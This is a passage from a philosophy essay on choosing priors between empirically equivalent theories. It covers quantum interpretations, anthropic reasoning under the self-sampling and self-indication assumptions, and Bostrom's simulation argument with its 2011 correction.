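If none of these rules yields a single probability, we could use a range, as some Bayesians do when they represent uncertain opinion by a range of probabilities and apply Bayes' theorem to every value in it. Suppose we put the probability that we live in a simulation between 0.1% and 50%. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 in favour of an ordinary world would lower the range to about 0.001% to 1%. If the simulation is empirically equivalent to an ordinary world, no observation would change the range.

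A range of priors is more honest than a precise figure that nobody can defend, but its endpoints also need defending. Someone who tries to avoid this by including every probability between 0 and 1 will learn nothing even from good evidence. However strong the evidence against a hypothesis, some prior in the range is high enough to leave it probable, so the range still runs from 0 to 1 afterwards.

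Adlam and Barandes go further and suggest that there may be no rationally compelling way to choose priors in general, or to assign a probability to the simulation hypothesis in particular. They argue that we cannot read probabilities off the structure of the world, and that a principle telling us what to believe needs a goal that the belief would help us achieve. Predicting well is such a goal, but it gives us no reason to favour one of two hypotheses that make the same predictions. So if one person gives one of them a probability of 1% and another gives it 30%, perhaps neither is making a mistake.

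### Three theories of the quantum world

We can try these rules on theories that physicists take seriously by turning to quantum mechanics. Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wavefunction, which assigns a number, called an amplitude, to each place where the particle might be. The Schrödinger equation determines how the wavefunction changes. According to the Born rule, the probability of finding the particle in a place is the squared size of the amplitude there.

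The two-slit experiment, in which physicists fire atoms at a barrier with two narrow slits, shows that the wavefunction does more than record our ignorance of where a particle is. At some point on the screen behind the barrier, the amplitude might be 0.5 by way of one slit and −0.5 by way of the other. With either slit open alone, the relative probability that an atom arrives there is 0.5², or 0.25. With both open, we add the amplitudes before squaring, so the probability is (0.5 − 0.5)², or 0. Opening the second slit stops atoms from arriving there, which could not happen if the wavefunction only recorded our ignorance of their route.

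The difficulty comes when we apply the Schrödinger equation to the measuring device. If a particle's wavefunction is split between left and right, the equation predicts that the device ends up in a combination of reading "left" and reading "right", but we only ever see one reading.

In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed that the equation is correct and complete. On this view, an observer who looks at the device also enters a combined state, in which one part has seen "left" and another has seen "right". The two parts soon stop affecting each other because the difference between them leaves traces in countless surrounding air molecules and particles of light, a process called decoherence. Each part then develops like a separate world, so the proposal became known as the many-worlds interpretation.

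The physicists Louis de Broglie, in 1927, and David Bohm, in 1952, developed a theory with a single world, in which particles always have definite positions and the wavefunction guides them according to an additional law. We do not know a particle's exact starting position, but if the starting positions follow the Born rule, later measurements of position will too.

Collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation instead. In the best-known version, published by Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber in 1986, wavefunctions shrink to one place at random moments. This happens very rarely for a single particle but almost at once for anything as large as a measuring device. Sensitive experiments could detect the shrinking, so these theories are not empirically equivalent to the others. In *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026), Wallace reports that experiments have already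 ruled out many versions and may settle within a few decades whether any version is viable.

That leaves many worlds and de Broglie–Bohm theory, which predict the same results for slow particles when light plays no part. Many worlds seems simpler because it has one law instead of two, but it also has a vast number of worlds. Solomonoff's prior counts only the length of the program, so the extra worlds do not by themselves make the theory less probable. However, the program has to print one observer's data. Suppose she has made 1,000 measurements, each with two equally likely results. Under either theory the program needs about 1,000 extra bits, to pick out her branch in many worlds or to specify the starting positions that led to her results in de Broglie–Bohm. The comparison then depends on whether the guiding law takes more bits to write than the instructions for reading off a branch, and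 a change of programming language could reverse the answer.

Indifference fares worse because the probabilities it assigns depend on how we count theories. It gives many worlds and de Broglie–Bohm theory 1/2 each if we count one version of each, but de Broglie–Bohm theory has infinitely many versions. *Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) explains that we can alter its guiding law without changing any prediction by adding a flow that moves particles around without changing the share of them in each place, much as stirring a full basin moves the water without changing its depth. If we count nine versions, many worlds gets 1/10, and if we count 99, it gets 1/100.

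There is no agreement on whether other virtues can break the tie. *The Point of Primitive Ontology* (2022) supports Bohm's theory because it makes precise statements about particles that could simply be true, but accepts that it is not a fundamental theory in its present form. *Realistic From Far But Far From Realism* (2022) describes a proposal to choose on aesthetic grounds. *Disentangling scientific realism from anti-exceptionalism* (2025) concludes that there is no scientific reason to choose.

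### Why the sky is blue

Wallace denies that there is a tie. De Broglie–Bohm theory and the collapse theories cover slow particles, but much of physics needs quantum field theory, which describes light and the creation and destruction of particles. He argues that nobody has a version of either that reproduces the predictions of quantum field theory, such as the exact colour of the sky, which depends on how air molecules scatter light.

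The gap is wider than it seems, because these theories have to describe the measuring device as well as the particle. Even a two-slit experiment with slow electrons usually ends in a flash of light on a phosphor screen, so they cannot reproduce it. Wallace examines eight experiments that the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses to explain quantum mechanics, and finds that neither theory can reproduce any of them as Maudlin describes them. The original Stern–Gerlach experiment of the 1920s, in which physicists collected silver atoms on a plate until there were enough to see, is an exception.

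He also explains why the theories are hard to extend. Both rely on particle positions. In the theory of slow particles, these are exact, fundamental quantities, and they also determine where the pointer on a device is. In quantum field theory, particles are only approximate, so a law that guides particles exactly has nothing exact to apply to. For example, the measured mass and charge of an electron depend on the energy of the experiment, and at low energies protons and neutrons replace quarks as the useful description.

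The philosophers Craig Callender and Matthias Egg reply that this only moves the disagreement to which qualities of a theory matter most. Wallace cares most about how much of physics a theory covers, while the physicist Jean Bricmont, who defends de Broglie–Bohm, cares most about clarity and explanatory power. Callender compares these priorities to a dial that each side sets differently. Egg infers that a reasonable person could hold either view, and that choosing between them is therefore speculation.

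Wallace answers that getting the predictions right comes before virtues such as clarity, which are supposed to break ties between theories that fit the evidence equally well. The theories here do not fit it equally well. Newton's theory of gravity is simpler than Einstein's and agrees with it for slow objects in weak gravity, but nobody concludes that choosing between them is a matter of taste.

Wallace seems to be right about the theories that exist. A theory that makes no prediction about the colour of the sky gives that evidence no likelihood, so it can't have a Bayes factor of 1 against a theory that does. Callender and Egg could still say that the rivals are research programmes that may one day produce the missing predictions. Wallace accepts this description but doesn't think it creates a lasting tie, since astronomers who prefer dark matter and those who prefer a new law of gravity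 are in the same position. If someone completed a de Broglie–Bohm field theory that matched every prediction, the tie would return. Wallace also sets aside rival readings of the unaltered mathematics, such as Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation, which gives up the idea of a description from no particular point of view. He thinks many worlds is the only workable reading, but no experiment could show this.

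### Probability when everything happens

*An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026), a neutral survey, calls many worlds a coherent and mathematically conservative framework but says it is unclear how to justify the Born rule when every outcome occurs.

Suppose the Born rule gives "left" a probability of 0.9 and "right" 0.1, and we repeat the measurement ten times. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sequences of results, and on the many-worlds interpretation they all occur. Only 11 of them contain nine or more lefts, so if each sequence were equally probable, we would see nine or more lefts about 1% of the time. The Born rule gives 74%, and experiments agree with it. So indifference between branches gives the wrong answer. Wallace adds that there is no definite number of branches to count, since a more detailed description might turn 100 branches into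 10,000.

We can test many worlds only if it gives a probability that *we* see a given result. The probability that somebody sees it is 1 for every possible result, so using that as the likelihood would make all evidence useless.

Adlam and Barandes argue that many worlds cannot supply the probabilities given by the Born rule. The theory's supporters cannot add the rule as a basic law, because branches are not among the theory's basic ingredients. They cannot deduce it either, because no argument can derive probabilities from premises that contain none. Wallace and the physicist David Deutsch have tried to derive the rule from principles of rational choice, by showing that a rational person in a branching world would bet as it recommends. Adlam and Barandes ask why anyone should follow those principles. The usual answer is that following them makes success more probable, but that assumes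 the probabilities we were trying to derive, and in some branches people who violate all the principles still prosper. Adlam and Barandes also argue that the rule's past success gives us no reason to rely on it, since every possible future follows every possible past.

Steeger and Read (2026) defend the derivations against the charge of circularity in *Everettian chance in no uncertain terms*. Wallace notes that philosophers disagree about what objective probability is in any theory, and proposes that the squared amplitudes of branches simply are the probabilities. He thinks it is unwise to reject a very successful theory because it conflicts with our philosophical assumptions.

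Chance is puzzling in every theory, but this does not fully answer Adlam and Barandes. If there is a single world, only one of several possible outcomes happens, and a probability can at least be the chance that a given outcome is the one that happens. If there are many worlds, we know that every outcome will happen, so we have to say what we are uncertain about. Adlam and Barandes conclude that if many worlds with the Born rule added as an extra assumption is the best explanation available, we should look for a better one instead of believing it. Since de Broglie–Bohm's supporters have not accounted for the colour of the sky, and many worlds' supporters have not agreed on what its probabilities mean, anyone dividing up their confidence should probably keep a large share for a theory that nobody has written down yet.

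## Counting observers as evidence

Two hypotheses can make the same predictions about everything we could ever observe and still differ in how many people observe it. Suppose that on one theory the universe ends a little beyond the most distant galaxies we can see, while on another it has a trillion times the volume, with inhabited planets throughout. Nobody on Earth could tell which theory is true by looking at the sky. But the larger universe would contain many more people looking at a sky like ours, and some philosophers think this gives us evidence about which universe we live in.

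Bostrom uses the term "observation selection effect" for the way our data depend on somebody being there to have them. Just as a telephone survey will find that everyone who answers has a telephone, anyone who checks their own planet for life will find some, however rare life is. Life on Earth is therefore much weaker evidence about life on other planets than life on Mars would be.

The disagreement concerns self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who, where or when one is. "Somebody sees a sky like this" is practically certain on both theories of the universe, so its Bayes factor is about 1. The probability of "I see a sky like this" is harder to determine.

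### Two rules and a coin

An experimenter tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she creates one person in a white room. If it lands tails, she creates ten people in ten identical white rooms. You wake up in a white room, knowing all this. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

One answer comes from the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. This is some set of observers who actually exist, such as all the people in the experiment. Another comes from the self-indication assumption (SIA), under which your existence is evidence for hypotheses that contain more observers in your position. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, a doctoral thesis at Oxford, writes both rules as ways of updating a prior. For each hypothesis Hᵢ, let nᵢ be the number of observers with exactly your evidence if Hᵢ is true, and let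 rᵢ be the number in your reference class. Then

$$\text{SSA:}\quad P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,n_i/r_i}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,n_j/r_j}\qquad\qquad \text{SIA:}\quad P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,n_i}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,n_j}$$

There is one observer if the coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails. The fraction of observers who have your evidence is 1 in both cases, so SSA leaves the probability of heads at 1/2. SIA multiplies each prior by the number of observers who have your evidence, which is 1 for heads and 10 for tails, so the probability of heads falls to 1/11, or about 9%.

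Someone who follows SSA assumes they would have existed however the coin landed, so they learn nothing about the coin from waking up. Someone who follows SIA thinks of themselves as one of a vast number of possible people, most of whom never exist. If the experimenter creates ten people instead of one, each possible person is ten times as likely to be created. Carlsmith finds neither picture fully satisfying and judges the rules mainly by the answers they give.

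SIA and SSA agree when the total number of people is fixed. Suppose the experimenter always creates ten people. On heads she gives out one red jacket and nine blue ones, and on tails nine red and one blue. You see that yours is red. Under SIA, tails puts nine times as many people in your position, so the odds are 9 to 1 for tails. Under SSA, your chance of a red jacket was 1/10 on heads and 9/10 on tails, which gives the same odds, so the probability of heads is 10% under both rules.

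Someone who refuses to count observers, and considers only whether somebody has a red jacket, would stay at 50%, because somebody has one however the coin lands. Carlsmith thinks this is a clear mistake, because they were nine times as likely to have a red jacket themselves on tails. Bostrom worries more generally that if the universe is so large that somebody makes every possible observation, some of them by mistake, then "somebody observed this" is true on every theory and supports none of them. To do science in such a universe, we need a rule for "I observed this".

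The rules disagree again if the experimenter creates one person in a red jacket when the coin lands heads, and one in a red jacket and nine in blue jackets when it lands tails.

| Experiment | What you know | Heads under SSA | Heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads creates 1 person, tails creates 10 | You are awake | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Heads gives 1 red and 9 blue, tails gives 9 red and 1 blue | Your jacket is red | 1/10 | 1/10 |
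| Heads gives 1 red, tails gives 1 red and 9 blue | You are awake in the dark | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| Heads gives 1 red, tails gives 1 red and 9 blue | Your jacket is red | 10/11 | 1/2 |

In the last experiment, seeing the red jacket multiplies the odds of heads by ten under both rules. The rules differ only in what you should conclude from waking up. Under either rule, you will be very confident about how a fair coin landed, either before or after you see the jacket.

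### Which of the copies am I?

Both rules also need a way to divide probability among observers who have the same evidence. If the coin landed tails and the experimenter numbered the ten rooms, it seems natural to give each room 1/10. The philosopher Adam Elga defended a general version of this in 2004, arguing that people in the same world whose states are subjectively indistinguishable should give equal probability to being each of them. This indifference principle is narrower than the one that failed for the box factory, and it avoids the choice between lengths and areas because it counts people. Bostrom uses a similar principle for simulated minds.

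Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2022), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, examine Elga's attempt to prove his principle. In his argument, researchers duplicate a man called Al while he sleeps, and both men wake up unable to tell which of them they are. The researchers also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads, but they make the duplicate however it lands.

HA means "heads, and I am Al", TA means "tails, and I am Al", and TD means "tails, and I am the duplicate". The toss has nothing to do with who the waking man is, so he should still give heads 10% if he learned that he was Al. That makes TA nine times as probable as HA. Elga also claimed that the man should give heads 10% if he learned that either HA or TD was true, which makes TD nine times as probable as HA. TA and TD are therefore equally probable, so on tails the man is as likely to be Al as the duplicate. The same holds on heads,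 since the toss is irrelevant to who he is.

Elga supported the claim about HA and TD with another story, in which the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails. He argued that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads 10%.

Azhar and colleagues reply that the man has lost track of who he is, and that who he is now depends on the coin. Suppose that before he learned of the coma, he gave probability p to being Al. By Bayes' theorem, his probability for heads should then be

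$$P(H\mid HA\text{ or }TD)=\frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p+0.9\,(1-p)}$$

If p is 1/2, this comes to 10%, as Elga claimed. If p is 0.9, it comes to 50%. So Elga's figure is right only if the man already thinks he is equally likely to be Al or the duplicate, which is what Elga set out to prove.

The charge of circularity seems right, but it weakens the proof more than the principle. Azhar and colleagues think it reasonable to assign equal probabilities when there is no reason to do otherwise. Any reason Al thinks of for believing he is the original also occurs to the duplicate, so it is hard to see what could justify a probability of 90%. The philosopher Brian Weatherson doubts that Al should have a precise probability and suggests a range.

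### The presumptuous philosopher

The best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities to two theories of the universe. One implies a trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion. The evidence favours neither, but a cheap experiment would decide between them. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists not to bother, since the theory with more observers is a trillion times as probable. If they run the experiment anyway and the result favours the smaller universe by a million to one, the philosopher still believes in the larger one, at odds of a million to one.

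Many philosophers think this refutes SIA. The result is even more striking for theories that no experiment could separate, because no contrary evidence could offset the factor of a trillion.

Carlsmith agrees that this is a bad result but calls it "a bullet that we should consider biting". He points out that it arises only if we might be among the extra observers. If they could all see that they were near the edge of the universe, and we could see that we were at its centre, the number of people with our evidence would be the same on both theories. SIA would then favour neither theory, and the choice between them would depend on the physics. He adds that nobody should be certain of SIA. If someone is 90% confident of SIA and 10% confident of SSA, the simplest way to combine the two gives the smaller universe a probability of about 10% after the experiment, instead of one in a million.

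His main reply is that SSA is just as presumptuous. When we know that we are at the centre, the extra observers in the larger universe belong to our reference class, so we are a trillion times smaller a fraction of it. A follower of SSA would then favour the smaller universe by a trillion to one before any experiment. In the table too, SIA gives the lopsided answer in the dark and SSA gives it in the light.

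This is a good reply for SIA against SSA, but it doesn't make the philosopher's confidence reasonable. Carlsmith sees no important difference between the coin and the universe, since both involve multiplying a prior by a number of observers, but we know the coin's chance of heads, whereas the prior for a theory of the universe is a rough judgement. We learn little from a factor of a trillion if nobody can say whether the larger universe deserved a prior of one half or one in a trillion. The factor can also favour absurd theories. Suppose we give a probability of $10^{-20}$ to the theory that there are $10^{30}$ copies of your present experience. Under SIA, it becomes ten billion times as probable as an ordinary theory with one copy. Carlsmith compares this to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh everything else.

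### Doomsday and the reference class

The doomsday argument is the usual objection to SSA. Suppose the human race will end after either about 200 billion or about 200 trillion people have lived, and the evidence about wars, diseases and so on leads us to give these theories probabilities of 10% and 90%. If our reference class is all humans who ever live, each of us is one person in 200 billion on the first theory and one in 200 trillion on the second. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,000 in favour of the early end. The odds of an early end rise from 1:9 to 1,000:9, a probability of about 99%.

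Under SIA, the probability stays at 10%. Either way, one person has exactly your evidence, including your place in history, and the additional people in the longer future are people you know you are not. (SIA has a gloomy argument of its own, Carlsmith notes. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading between the stars. If it usually does so after the stage we have reached, then more civilisations reach our stage, and SIA favours that possibility.)

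Some people accept the doomsday argument, but SSA's implications about the future are harder to accept when we can control the number of people. Carlsmith imagines that you are the only person in existence and that a boulder is rolling towards a puppy. You have a button that creates a trillion people, and you firmly resolve to press it unless the boulder swerves. You will be one of about a trillion people if the boulder hits the puppy, but the only person if it swerves. So under SSA you should expect it to swerve, even though your resolution has no effect on the boulder.

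Carlsmith admits that SIA has a milder version of the problem. Suppose a machine will make a trillion copies of you in sealed rooms if the boulder swerves. Once you are in a sealed room, SIA makes you confident that the boulder swerved. But you would not expect this before going in, so you could not use the machine to reassure yourself about the puppy in advance.

SSA's answer also depends on whether the missing people died or never existed. Suppose that an experimenter creates one person with a red jacket and nine with blue jackets, all in the dark. She then tosses a coin, killing the nine if it lands heads and the one if it lands tails. Before the toss, each person gives 10% to having a red jacket. Red and blue have an equal chance of surviving, so a survivor should still give 10% to having a red jacket, and therefore to heads, since only the person in red survives heads. But if the experimenter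 had created one person on heads and nine on tails, SSA would give heads 50%. SIA gives 10% in both cases. It is hard to see why it should matter so much that other people lived briefly before they died.

SSA also depends on the choice of reference class. Suppose a fair coin toss creates one human and nine chimpanzees on heads, and ten humans on tails. You find that you are human. If chimpanzees are in your reference class, your chance of being human was 1/10 on heads and 1 on tails, so SSA gives heads a probability of 1/11. If they are not, SSA gives heads 1/2. The doomsday argument similarly depends on whether our descendants would belong to the class if they were, for example, computer copies of human brains.

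If the reference class includes only people with exactly your evidence, nᵢ/rᵢ is always 1, and SSA gives 50% in the case of the ten jackets, where both rules should give 10%. Bostrom proposes that the class can change with what you know. While you are in the dark, it contains people in the dark, and after you see that your jacket is red, it contains people who know that theirs is red. This would keep the probability of heads at 1/2 throughout the last experiment in the table. Carlsmith objects that the proposal breaks the ordinary rules for learning from evidence, and that using the same class for the ten jackets makes the answer there 50% again.

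Bostrom also compares reference classes to priors. Reasonable people may choose different ones, and we should trust conclusions more when they hold for many choices. The comparison helps, but we know what a prior represents, while nobody has explained what would make one reference class correct.

### Ordinary updating, with and without copies

Armstrong (2021), in *SIA is basically just Bayesian updating on existence*, argues that puzzles about copies have made the subject seem stranger than it is. If none of the theories contains an exact duplicate of you, SIA only requires applying Bayes' theorem to the fact that you exist. A theory with prior pᵢ that gives you probability qᵢ of existing has a posterior proportional to pᵢqᵢ. An outsider who learned that you exist would update in the same way.

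On this view, SIA favours theories that make your existence likely, and whether these contain many other people depends on the prior. Suppose there are a trillion planets, and we give equal probability to the theory that all of them have life and the theory that exactly one does, with each planet equally likely to be the one. Learning that Earth has life then favours life everywhere by a trillion to one. If each planet instead has an independent 50% chance of life, learning that Earth has life leaves every other planet at 50%, and the expected number of living planets rises only from 500 billion to 500 billion and a half. So the presumptuous philosopher's confidence comes partly from the assumption that the two theories were equally probable to begin with. Physicists might have good reason to assume this, though, and then the result stands.

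How the outsider learns that we exist also matters. An astronomer who picks a planet in advance and finds life on it has good evidence that life is common. If a colleague instead shows the astronomer a planet because it has life, the astronomer learns only that at least one planet has life. SIA treats our existence like the discovery of life on a planet picked in advance.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a method that combines updating on one's existence with SSA's random choice of an observer. Imagine a program that simulates a universe, picks one of the observers at random, if there are any, and prints out everything about her. The probability that the output describes a particular person, Alice, is the probability that she exists times the probability that the program picks her if she does. If there are M observers, each with a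 tiny chance ε of matching Alice in every detail, this is

$$M\varepsilon\times\frac{1}{M}=\varepsilon$$

The number of observers cancels, so Alice can rule out theories on which there would probably be no observers at all, but her existence gives her no evidence about how many there are. The presumptuous philosopher's argument no longer works, and when a coin toss decides whether one person or ten are created, each outcome keeps its probability of 1/2. The doomsday argument still works, because Alice's details include her place in the order of human births. Only one person can have that place, so the factor M drops out of the first term, and the probability is ε/N if N humans ever live.

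Brewer and colleagues defend this kind of reasoning with an example about countries. Alice has lived in a cell all her life. She knows she was born in Wales and that the only other country under consideration is the United States, but she doesn't know the population of either. If she initially treats every possible Welsh share of the combined population as equally likely, her Welsh birth raises the probability that Wales is the larger country from 1/2 to 3/4. The United States is in fact far larger, but any statistical method can mislead someone with unusual data. If everyone in both countries reasoned as she does, most of them would be right.

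They also argue that the choice of reference class does not matter, as long as the class is large enough for the question. Suppose Alice widens hers to the whole of the United Kingdom and North America. The Welsh share of this larger group equals the Welsh share of Wales and the United States combined, multiplied by those two countries' share of the larger group. The second number is also unknown, but if it has no connection with the first, her conclusion about Wales and the United States stays the same.

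But in the puzzles about counting observers, the two numbers are often connected. Suppose, as before, that a coin creates one person on heads and ten on tails, and that a million chimpanzees exist either way. If the reference class includes only people, the probability of heads is 1/2. If it also includes the chimpanzees, people make up 1/1,000,001 of the class on heads and 10/1,000,010 on tails, so the probability of heads is almost exactly 1/11, the answer that SIA gives. Widening the class changes the result because the coin determines what share of the wider class is human. Brewer and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that connected unknowns add a further term to the calculation. Their argument therefore doesn't solve the problem for hypotheses that differ in how many people like us there are.

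Copying observers causes problems for every version of ordinary updating. *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, a post on an online forum, describes a woman who goes to sleep on Sunday before a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, she wakes on Monday in room 1. If it lands tails, the experimenter copies her, and one woman wakes in each of rooms 1 and 2. On Tuesday each woman learns her room number.

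On Sunday, the probability of heads is 1/2. On Tuesday, a woman in room 2 knows that the coin landed tails, so her probability for heads is 0. A woman in room 1 knows that exactly one person would have her evidence whether the coin landed heads or tails, so ordinary updating leaves her probability for heads at 1/2. But today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities we might have later, weighted by how likely each is. The weighted average of 1/2 and 0 is 1/2 only if she was certain on Sunday to end up in room 1, and she wasn't. SIA breaks the averaging rule, because the probability of heads falls from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, although she knew that she would wake. SSA follows the rule, but gives heads a probability of 2/3 in room 1.

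It is not obvious that the averaging rule should still apply when a person is copied. A reply to the post describes a woman who still gives heads probability 1/2 on Monday. On Sunday she accepts a bet that loses $6 on heads and wins $7 on tails. On Monday she accepts one that wins $5 on heads and loses $4 on tails. Both look favourable, but on tails two women accept the Monday bet, so their shared account loses $1 however the coin lands. This supports SIA if each woman decides as though her choice affected only her own bet. If she realises that her copy will choose as she does, she can refuse the Monday bet and still give heads 1/2.

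Armstrong (2011) proposes a theory of what people in these situations should do, rather than what they should believe. In the case of the coin that creates one person on heads and ten on tails, suppose everyone who wakes can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. If they all care about total winnings, the break-even price is 10/11 of a dollar, because ten people gain 1/11 each on tails and one person loses 10/11 on heads. If they care about average winnings per person, the break-even price is 50 cents. These prices match the probabilities that SIA and SSA, respectively, give to tails, but calculating them requires only the coin's known chance of 1/2. Carlsmith replies that this leaves open the question of what to believe. A person who wonders whether the universe contains many copies of them wants to know what is true, and may have no bet to make.

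### Infinitely many observers

If a hypothesis implies that infinitely many people have our evidence, and its prior is above zero, SIA gives zero probability to every hypothesis on which the number is finite. A follower of SIA would therefore be certain that the universe is infinite, which cosmologists regard as an open question. SSA can instead make us certain that the universe is finite. If we know enough about our position to narrow it down to a finite group of observers, that group is a zero fraction of an infinite reference class, so SSA rules out an infinite universe.

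Comparing two infinite universes is harder still. Suppose that tails creates an endless line of people in red jackets, while heads creates an endless line in which one person in every million has a red jacket and the rest have blue. If you see that your jacket is red, you should surely think that the coin landed tails. But the number of people in red jackets is infinite either way, so the counts that SIA compares don't favor tails. SSA uses the fraction of people in red jackets, which is infinity divided by infinity and has no definite value.

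We could walk along the line from some starting point and find the value that the fraction of red jackets approaches. On heads this gives one in a million, as we would hope, but the answer depends on the order in which people stand. Suppose an endless line alternates between red and blue, so that the fraction approaches 1/2. Because neither colour ever runs out, we can rearrange the same people as one red, two blue, one red, two blue, and so on, and the fraction then approaches 1/3. Carlsmith objects to any method on which moving people around changes what they should believe, even though their evidence stays the same.

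Elga's principle also fails when infinitely many people have your evidence. The probabilities that each of them is you must add up to one, but equal probabilities add up to zero if each is zero and to infinity if each is positive. Cosmologists call the search for a better way of weighting observers the measure problem.

Carlsmith still prefers SIA to SSA, but concludes that we should be cautious about applying it to the real universe. He takes some comfort in the fact that other respectable theories, such as the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, also break down when infinities are involved. That is less reassuring here because many of the multiverses that physicists propose are infinite, and the rules therefore give no clear answer for some of the hypotheses that observation can least help us assess.

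## The simulation argument and the probabilities drawn from it

In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom counts observers to connect the simulation hypothesis with predictions about technology. He avoids most of the dispute between SSA and SIA by assuming a finite universe and comparing groups of people within it, where the two rules agree. His conclusion is weaker than the argument's reputation suggests, because he argues only that at least one of three claims is true, one of which is that we live in a simulation.

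### Three options

Bostrom assumes that consciousness does not require a living brain, so a sufficiently detailed computer simulation of a brain would have experiences. He also estimates the computing power of a "posthuman" civilisation, meaning one that has developed the powerful technologies we can already see to be physically possible. *A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) repeats his estimate that such a civilisation, with the resources of a single planet, could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second using less than a millionth of its processing power. Simulating a trillion of these histories would take less than two weeks. Bostrom calls them ancestor simulations, because in each one a civilisation recreates its own past or a variation on it.

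Let p be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, N the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and H the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it reaches that stage. For every H people who live outside simulations, there are on average pN simulated histories of H people each. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is therefore

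$$f_{\text{sim}}=\frac{pNH}{pNH+H}=\frac{pN}{pN+1}$$

N is an average that includes posthuman civilisations that run no simulations, so it equals qM, where q is the fraction that run them and M is the average number each of those runs. If M is a trillion and p and q are both 1%, then pqM is 100 million, and only about one person in 100 million lives outside a simulation. With the same M, the simulated fraction falls below 99% only if pqM is less than 99, which requires p or q to be smaller than one in 100,000.

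The last step of the simulation argument uses an indifference principle. If 99% of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you know nothing that bears on whether you do, you should be 99% confident that you do. Bostrom needs a broader principle than Elga's, which covers only people who cannot tell their states apart, because he applies it to people whose experiences differ in detail. In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, Birch objects that Bostrom trusts our evidence about computers while doubting our evidence about ourselves.

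Some people object that we might belong to the early generation that exists before anyone builds a simulation. Bostrom (2025) agrees in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that this is possible. But if the vast majority of people with experiences like ours were simulated, and everyone with such experiences guessed that they were early, almost all of them would be wrong.

Bostrom's simulation argument concludes that at least one of three options is true: almost all civilisations at our level die out before becoming posthuman (extinction), almost no posthuman civilisations run many ancestor simulations (disinterest), or we almost certainly live in a simulation (simulation). Bostrom has repeatedly had to explain that he is not arguing for any particular one of them, and he complained that the philosopher Anthony Brueckner had misconstrued the argument (Bostrom 2009). People often tell him that they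 accept the argument and that one option is obviously right, but they disagree about which, and he thinks many of them are overconfident.

The simulation argument rules out believing both that our descendants may well run huge numbers of ancestor simulations and that we are not in one ourselves, a combination many people find natural.

It also allows ordinary evidence to affect the probability that we live in a simulation. Suppose we give each option a probability of one third, and then discover that advanced technology brings dangers that almost no civilisation could survive. If this discovery was three times as likely if extinction is true as if either of the others is, the probability of extinction rises to 60% and the other two fall to 20% each. The simulation hypothesis becomes less probable relative to extinction, which makes a prediction about technology, but its odds against disinterest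 stay the same.

### The 2011 correction

Bostrom's formula contains a mistake that he and Kulczycki reported eight years later. It uses the same average population, H, for civilisations that run simulations and for those that do not. Suppose one civilisation of 900 billion people dies out, while another becomes posthuman after 100 billion people have lived in it and runs ten ancestor simulations. Then p, the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman, is 1/2, and N, the average number of simulations each posthuman civilisation runs, is 10, so the formula gives 5/6, or 83%. But a trillion people live in the simulations and a trillion lived outside them, so the true fraction of people who are simulated is 50%.

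The mistake matters because all three options could be false at once. This would happen if 99 civilisations each had 100 billion people and ran 1,000 simulations with as many people in each, while one civilisation with a billion billion people died out. Nearly all civilisations would become posthuman, and all of those would run simulations, but only about 1% of people would live in one.

Bostrom and Kulczycki's simplest repair is to assume that civilisations without simulations are not astronomically more populous than those with them. Let H now be the average population of the civilisations that run simulations. Suppose the other civilisations average at most a million × H people, and each simulating civilisation runs at least a trillion simulations. If more than 1% of people live outside simulations, there must be about 10 billion × H of these people for each simulating civilisation. That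 requires about 10,000 civilisations without simulations for every one that runs them. If 99 or more of the 10,000 became posthuman, at most 1% of posthuman civilisations run simulations, which is disinterest. If fewer than 99 did, about 99% of all civilisations never became posthuman, which is extinction.

The assumption is hard to reject. If simulating civilisations have 100 billion people each, it would be false only if the others averaged more than 100 million billion. Even with a steady population of 20 billion, a civilisation would take about 100 million years to reach that total, which is ample time to die out or become posthuman.

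Another repair uses our place in history. Suppose we rank everyone by how close their birth was to the creation of the first one-megahertz processor. Only one person in each history can have a rank of exactly one billion. If that is your rank, a civilisation that lasts 100 million years contains no more people in your position than a short-lived one, so its length no longer distorts the count.

This repair works only if we know nothing else that sets us apart from simulated people. Suppose we learned that civilisations that run simulations always start within a year of creating that processor, and that they shut down any simulated civilisation that has not started running its own within a few years of creating one. We have had such processors for decades and have simulated nobody, so this would be evidence that we are not in a simulation.

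Wehr (2017) tries to write both repairs in formal logic, reports errors in each, and argues that they are persuasive partly because they use vague words for quantities. The calculation above, for example, treats a civilisation that runs a billion simulations as one that does not run many.

### Haggling over the obstacles

To get a probability from the argument, we have to judge how likely it is that something prevents large numbers of simulations. In *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, Chalmers (2024) calls any such obstacle a "sim blocker" and concludes, "Either there are sim blockers or we are probably sims". Besides extinction and disinterest, possible obstacles are that simulated people might be unable to be conscious and that convincing simulations might take too much computing power.

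If the obstacles are independent, we can multiply the chances that each is absent. Two obstacles that are each 50% likely leave a 25% chance that there are none, and four leave about 6%. Four that are each 30% likely leave 24%. The result depends on both how many obstacles we list and how likely we think each one is.

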